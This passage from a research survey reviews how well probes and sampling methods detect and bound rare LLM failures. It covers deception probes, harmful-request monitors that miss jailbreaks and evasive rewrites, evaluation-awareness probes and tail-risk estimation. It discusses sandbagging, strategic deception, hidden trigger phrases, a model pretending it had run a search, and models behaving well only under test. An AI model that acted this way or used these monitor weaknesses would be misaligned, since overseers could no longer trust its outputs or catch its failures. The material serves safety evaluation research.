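Researchers also disagree about what a deception probe should flag. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement by a model playing a medieval physician as a lie, since it contradicts what the model says in its normal role. *Position* treats a model as honest when it is playing a medieval peasant, being sarcastic, rehearsing a scene or translating a deceptive line. It reports that the 2025 probes often flagged such harmless cases. The same flag could therefore count as a success in one study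 and a false alarm in the other, so a probe's error rate means little until its users have settled on a definition of deception.

Evidence suggests that some of what these probes learn is general. *Rift* (2026) found that a deception probe transferred between languages even after the researchers padded the honest prompts from about 43 to 73 tokens to match the length of the deceptive ones. Transfer between prompt formats and model families was less clear, because prompt structure accounted for part of that transfer.

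In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked directly for the part of a deception probe that generalizes. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading reports and sandbagging, among other tasks. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the training data varied most, then tried probes that used only a few of those directions.

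| Probe | Insider trading report, AUC | Sandbagging, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen with labelled target data | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

About 15 well-chosen directions were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the target. Finding them required labelled examples from the target, which developers lack when they face a new kind of deception. The alternative was to have a language model read the training examples at each end of a direction and judge whether the contrast would generalise. Selecting directions this way closed 78% of the gap to the best selection for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging, the less familiar task.

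### Probes for harmful requests

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes' accuracy was above 98% on held-out examples from the same datasets, but at most 44%, and in one case zero, on two unseen collections of harmful requests. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data, which suggests that high accuracy on that data did not require recognising harmfulness.

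To find out what the probes had learned, researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. After a language model rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill a Python process". When asked directly, the language models classified at least 96.5% of requests correctly, so they could make the distinction that the probes missed.

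These accuracies depend on the threshold, so part of the collapse may come from a shift in the scores. Training on one harmful dataset also prepares a probe poorly for others. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used 13 benchmarks and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. They also added an instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify it, and read the activations there. This raised the average AUC by up to about 0.04. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", and David and Fomin do not claim that the probe measures harmfulness. With Llama, an instruction merely to read the message carefully helped on two datasets and cut the AUC on a third from 0.83 to 0.63, while the average barely changed.

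The Gemini study is the strongest case for careful engineering. Kramár and colleagues built probes for requests to help with cyberattacks, kept all prompts separate between training, validation and testing, and tested on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. The table compares the simple averaging probe with the one they selected for further experiments:

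| Test data | Averaging probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% |
| Short harmless questions about cybersecurity | 11.41% | 6.71% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% |
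| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% |
| Attacks rewritten by Gemini to evade detection | 47.56% | 42.46% |

The long prompts are mostly computer code and can exceed 900,000 tokens. If a probe averages its scores over a prompt that long, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up only 1/18,000 of the tokens being averaged. The selected probe instead scores every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, because a single misleading token can trigger one, and one design flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe avoided both problems even though it was trained without long prompts. Training on them directly cost 22 times as much.

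Combining this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The study supports fairly specific claims about long prompts and known jailbreaks, but Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

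### From a flag rate to a true rate

Let r be the detection rate, the share of true cases that the probe flags, and f the false positive rate, the share of other cases it flags. If the true rate is π, the flag rate q is:

q = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula, with confidence intervals, for language models that grade outputs. In the company's case, suppose tests found a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The true rate is then (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or about 0.56%. If the false positive rate on live traffic is really 1.4%, it is only about 0.11%. Out of 100,000 conversations:

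| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 1.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 562 | 113 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 506 | 102 |
| False alarms | 994 | 1,398 |
| Total flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The company sees only the last row, which is the same in both cases. An increase of 0.4 percentage points in the false positive rate is realistic, since the selected Gemini probe's rate rose by 0.53 points from short to long prompts. An error in the detection rate matters much less here. If the detection rate were 80% instead of 90%, with false positives at 1%, the estimate would rise only from 0.56% to 0.63%.

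Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to banned content. As a rule of thumb, they correct the estimate once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when r − f is small, that is, when the detector flags true cases only slightly more often than others. On long prompts, the averaging probe in the Gemini study flagged 0.87% of attacks and 0.5% of ordinary traffic, so its flag rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.87% if the traffic went from entirely harmless to entirely harmful. A low flag rate can also be uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on AI agents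 that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the check flagged nothing, leaving no signal to correct. Zero flags can still support an upper limit on the true rate, but only if the detection rate for the relevant cases is known.

A claim about how often a behaviour occurs therefore needs three measurements on the target distribution: the probe's flag rate, its false positive rate on harmless inputs, and its detection rate on the kinds of true case that occur there. Test sets often give the wrong detection rate because they contain a different mix of cases, such as mostly instructed deception.

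The detection rate of deception probes may not be measurable yet. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. In one test, Gemini played a secret agent who lies to the president, but it wrote the scene like fiction, with stage directions. In another, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini seemed to accept this, so it may not have been lying when it called itself Qwen. Until researchers can label such cases, they cannot reliably estimate how often strategic deception occurs from how often a probe flags it.

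Harmful requests are easier to label, but measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations. Dobi and colleagues use a cheaper approach, in which a risk model decides which items to label but does not supply the labels. Applied to conversations, the estimate is:

π ≈ Σᵢ (yᵢ/pᵢ) / Σᵢ (1/pᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if labelling shows that sampled conversation i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is proportional to its chance of selection. High-scoring conversations are more likely to be sampled, so each gets less weight in the estimate. A probe could supply the scores. If every conversation has some chance of selection and the labels are accurate, a poor probe would widen the margin of error without biasing the estimate in a large sample. The margin may be very wide if many harmful conversations have low scores, because the sample will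 contain few of them and each will get a lot of weight.

### Varying topic, format, language and length together

Most tests of probes change one condition at a time. The Gemini tests, for example, include jailbreaks and long attacks, but all the jailbreaks are short, so the results do not show whether the probe would catch a jailbreak inside a long prompt. Sensitivity analysts would vary the conditions together.

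Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this with two conditions. Earlier researchers had trained probes to detect whether a model is being tested or used normally, but test prompts tend to look like exam questions and ordinary prompts like chat. Devbunova crossed the two conditions and measured how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified prompts as tests:

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
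|---|---|---|
| Tests in exam format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use in exam format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the probe with the usual training, format accounts for 99.9% of the variance among the four percentages, while for the probe trained on all four groups, the prompt's purpose accounts for 99.7%. The usual test compares only the first and last rows, so it could not have distinguished these two probes.

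The improved probe still did not learn to recognise tests in general. It classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use. Balancing format in the training data removed format as a cue, but the probe may have learned to recognise a prompt's source instead, because all the ordinary prompts in its training came from one collection of chats.

A fuller study of a harmful-request probe could cross five topics, four formats, five languages and three lengths, for a total of 300 combinations. Changing one condition at a time from short English chat would cover only 14 of them. With labelled prompts for a random selection of combinations, analysts could compute first-order and total indices for each condition, separately for false alarms and missed attacks. If language had a small first-order index but a large total index for missed attacks, the probe might be failing only on,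 say, long prompts in certain languages. With 100 prompts per combination and a true error rate of 10%, chance alone would make the measured rates vary by about three percentage points, and analysts would have to subtract this variance before computing the indices.

The same measurements would help keep a rate claim up to date. The live false positive rate is the average of the false positive rates for each combination, weighted by the combination's share of harmless traffic. For the selected Gemini probe, it would be 0.75% if a tenth of that traffic consisted of long prompts and 0.97% if half did. With a flag rate of 1.5% and a detection rate of 90%, the estimated true rate would be 0.84% and 0.60% respectively. This adjustment works only while the error rate within each combination stays the same, so developers would still need to label fresh samples of live traffic.

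## Can averages over sampled inputs rule out rare behaviour?

A failure that happens once in a million queries barely changes an average. Suppose a model's output has variance 1, and a trigger phrase that appears at random in one input in a million raises the output by 1. The phrase raises the average output by 0.000001 and contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, where p is its probability, or about a millionth of the total. An analyst who screened features by their total indices would discard the phrase. But a service that answers a billion queries would produce the failure about a thousand times.

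A larger effect would be easier to notice, since variance grows with the square of the effect. The phrase would account for about 1% of the variance if it added 100 instead of 1. But many outputs, such as the probability of a harmful answer, can't change by more than 1, so a failure can't be large enough to make up for its rarity. A sample of 10,000 inputs has only a 1% chance of containing the phrase. If the phrase is absent, it affects neither the average nor the individual attributions.

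### What a clean test shows

Testers can count failures instead of averaging scores. If the true failure rate is p and the n test inputs are independent draws from the input distribution, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

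p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The rule holds only if the probe or grader that checks the outputs catches every failure. If it catches only half, the limit doubles.

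Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than finding an upper bound for it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure are enough to show that the rate is probably no higher than 1 in 100,000.

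In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers use this kind of reasoning on a large scale. They take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have a new model write the next reply. They then grade these replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. After releasing GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 samples of real traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none.

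For one kind of misbehaviour that never appeared, the rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004%. Williams and colleagues more cautiously assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raises the limit to about 0.003%, or almost 30,000 cases in a billion replies. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

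### When the inputs change

The rule of three applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from. Suppose later inputs come from a different distribution q, under which no input is more than K times as likely as it was under p. The failure rate can then be at most K times as high, so after n clean runs the limit becomes:

P_q(failure) ≤ 3K/n

A moderate change in how people use a model might have a K of 10, which would raise the limit after 3 million clean runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. If q includes inputs that p never produces, K is infinite and the test provides no evidence about those inputs. In the climate ensemble, for example, no version with a standard entrainment coefficient showed more than 8°C of warming, so sampling more of those versions could not have revealed the extreme ones.

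K also has no useful limit when someone searches for a trigger. Suppose a model misbehaves only if the prompt contains one particular ten-digit number. It would almost certainly pass a random test of 3 million prompts, but anyone who learned the number could make it fail every time.

Changes in ordinary traffic can have a fairly small effect on forecasts. When Williams and colleagues used conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the change in conversations accounted for an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. Their largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how its tools behaved.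 When they replaced recent private data with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Measures designed for the tail

Monte Carlo filtering is one of several ways sensitivity analysts study extreme outputs directly. As Scholbeck and colleagues describe it, the analyst runs the model on random inputs, separates the outputs that fall in a region of interest from the rest, and compares the inputs of the two groups to see which features are associated with the extreme outputs. If a tenth of all complaints are in Spanish but nine-tenths of the failures are, language is an obvious possible cause. The analyst can use the same runs to examine any number of features, but comparing features one at a time can miss interactions. For example, if a model fails only when two random yes/no features agree, each feature is "yes" in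 half of the failures and half of the successes.

An alternative is to compute the usual variance-based indices for a new output, I, which is 1 if the original output exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If P is the probability of exceeding the threshold, the total index of input i becomes:

Tᵢ = P(redrawing Xᵢ changes I) / (2P(1 − P))

Dividing by the variance of I removes the effect of rarity. If the trigger phrase is the only cause of failures, its total index rises from a millionth to 1. First-order indices can still mislead when a failure requires two rare conditions at once, as with the two pumps.

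A third approach compares whole distributions of the output. Razavi and colleagues list several measures of the difference between the output's overall distribution and its distribution when one input is fixed. The Borgonovo index averages the area between the two density curves:

δᵢ = ½ E[∫ |g(y) − g(y | Xᵢ)| dy]

Here g(y) is the density of the output. The PAWN measure uses the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. These measures detect changes in the output distribution's shape that leave its variance unchanged, but they may not be sensitive to rare events. For the trigger phrase, δᵢ is at most about two millionths, because it averages over all the inputs without the phrase. The largest gap across the fixed values would reveal the effect, but only if the analyst thought to fix the phrase as present.

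The table shows roughly how many runs each approach would take for ten inputs. The first two figures apply if the analyst needs about 100 failures in the basic sample. The third applies if the analyst does 500 runs at each of ten fixed values per input, plus 500 with nothing fixed.

| Approach | Failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | Failure rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo filtering | 100,000 | 100 million |
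| First-order and total indices for exceeding a threshold | 1.2 million | 1.2 billion |
| Comparing whole distributions | 50,500 | 50,500, but the failure barely registers |

The 1,000-token prompts considered earlier cost a tenth of a cent per run. At that price, filtering for a one-in-a-million failure would cost about $100,000, and computing the indices would cost about $1.2 million. Both methods explain failures that the analyst has already found, so they don't help when a sample contains no failures.

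### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing inputs from another distribution, s, that makes failures more common, and then correcting for the change:

P(failure) = E_s[(p(x)/s(x)) × fail(x)]

Here fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, and the model fails on a tenth of the prompts that contain it. A tester who puts the phrase in half of 1,000 prompts will see about 50 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.5, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in 10 million, which is the true rate. But if a second phrase also causes failures and the tester doesn't know about it, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low.

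Kim and colleagues look for suitable distributions automatically. They gave three models school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, using about 100,000 versions of each problem. Failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their method runs the model on a sample, shifts the distribution towards values that appeared in failures, and repeats. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. But they left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse, so the results don't show how the method performs when the first sample contains no failures.

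A model can also fail only rarely on the same prompt, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

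Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with fewer runs by steering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

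### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling still requires finding inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, explain why this can be infeasible even when the failure's probability is easy to estimate. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. We couldn't find an input that gives one particular code, but we could estimate that code's probability well by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton therefore looked for estimates that use a model's activations instead of examples of the failure.

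They tested transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was that a given token received the highest score after a random string, with each token in the string drawn independently from one of eight distributions. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to measure the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to score highest even once under ordinary sampling.

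Their main activation-based method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final activations from each run into a component along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, turning 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial samples. This works if the component and the remainder are independent, but the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

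Both importance sampling methods had lower average error than this one, which did better than a simple bell-curve estimate. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates to fit the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. Someone auditing a new model would not know the true probabilities, so they could not make this adjustment.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods on the same benchmark with a score that allows estimates of zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its errors were more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it did better on the one-layer and four-layer models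 and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for more, quadratic logit decomposition did better. An auditor who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

Even the probabilities this benchmark treats as true are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the relative standard error is about 48%. The activation-based methods also count combinations of activations that text may be unable to produce. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence and say the estimates do not certify a model as safe.

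Wu and Hilton suggest a more ambitious use, which is to detect a model that behaves well only in tests. An auditor could define an input distribution wide enough to include anything the model might meet after release, and estimate the probability of catastrophe under it. That probability could be extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform distribution over 100-token prompts gives each prompt a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, so an auditor would have to distinguish that probability from zero to rule out a single bad prompt.

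### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method belongs to a family that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂, …, F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then:

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_m₋₁)

A probability of one in a million can be estimated in six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens or repeat itself endlessly. They run 1,000 prompts and keep the 10% that score highest for the behaviour. They then make small random changes to these prompts, discard any change that lowers the score below the cutoff for that 10%, and repeat the process with a higher cutoff. Each stage after the first takes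 900 runs, so reaching one in a million would take about 5,500 runs.

The method needs no access to a model's internals. It took between 200 and 3,700 runs on ten open models and two commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, had an estimated 0.034% probability of exceeding the length limit. Ordinary sampling with the same number of runs, 3,700, would have found about one such response. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with ordinary sampling in the four cases they compared, but they did not validate the method for much rarer events.

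Their prompts are unusual. Each starts as 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula converts into 40 tokens using the embeddings of a language model. Changing the model that supplies the embeddings changes the distribution of prompts, and the estimates can change a great deal with it:

| Model tested | Over 20,000 tokens, prompts from its own embeddings | Over 20,000 tokens, prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
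|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

For Nemotron, the estimates differ by a factor of almost 60. Both may be correct, because they cover different prompts. Eshra and colleagues recommend using one fixed distribution to compare models and say that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

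Working in stages also requires a score that rises as prompts get closer to causing the failure. Response length can rise gradually, so a prompt that produces 3,000 tokens may be close to one that produces 20,000. With the secret ten-digit number, a prompt with nine correct digits gets the same normal response as one with none, so there are no intermediate levels to use as stages.

### Forecasting from small samples

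Developers often want to know how bad the worst of many queries will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a query produces a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A query can have a probability of 0.01% and appear safe in every test. Let Q(n) be the level that one query in n exceeds. They assume that, for large n, this level follows a straight line on a transformed scale:

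−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + d × ln n

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to more queries. For example, suppose Q is about 0.00001% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.03% for the riskiest in 1,000, so that −ln Q falls from 16 to 8. If −ln Q keeps halving with every tenfold increase in n, Q is about 2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 14% for the riskiest in 100,000.

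They tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models. Forecasts of the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries, based on samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities. The average error was still equivalent to a factor of about 50.

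This kind of forecast can predict failures before any occur, which the rule of three can't do. However, it depends on the largest values continuing the trend in the sample, and a separate trigger with no milder versions in the test would break that trend. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, though they note that real attackers may adapt to the model.

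### Bounds by proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so running the network on all of them is a practical way to prove its exact accuracy. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, too many for this to be practical.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of the network to shorten such proofs. In simplified form, suppose the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. A program can check how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, for about 2,000 pairs. It can then check how strongly attending to each number favours each of the 64 possible outputs, which takes another 4,096 calculations. Combining the worst results from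 both checks shows which inputs the network must get right. This gives a lower bound on its accuracy with far less computation than 17 million runs would take.

According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later papers on it, this method can also test mechanistic explanations. The program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound and a shorter proof. A wrong explanation should lead to a weak bound rather than a false one, because the program still has to prove the bound from the weights.

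Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model makes proofs about it shorter, but they tested only one-layer transformers without MLP blocks, on the task of finding the largest number. They also could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy to the output.

The main obstacle they identify is that small errors accumulate when an explanation leaves out details of the network that have no obvious structure. If ten parts of a network each contribute an unexplained error of up to 0.1, a worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 1. If the errors are independent and vary in sign, the typical total is only about 0.3. The bound can therefore be much looser than the network's real performance, and the gap is likely to grow with the number of parts.

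An accuracy bound also has to be extremely tight to exclude rare failures. A proof of 99% accuracy on all 17 million inputs would still allow up to 170,000 failures. But for the inputs the proof does cover, the guarantee holds no matter how often they occur, so an attacker can't make the network fail on them. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. That could give tighter bounds for larger networks, but it would give up this protection against attackers.
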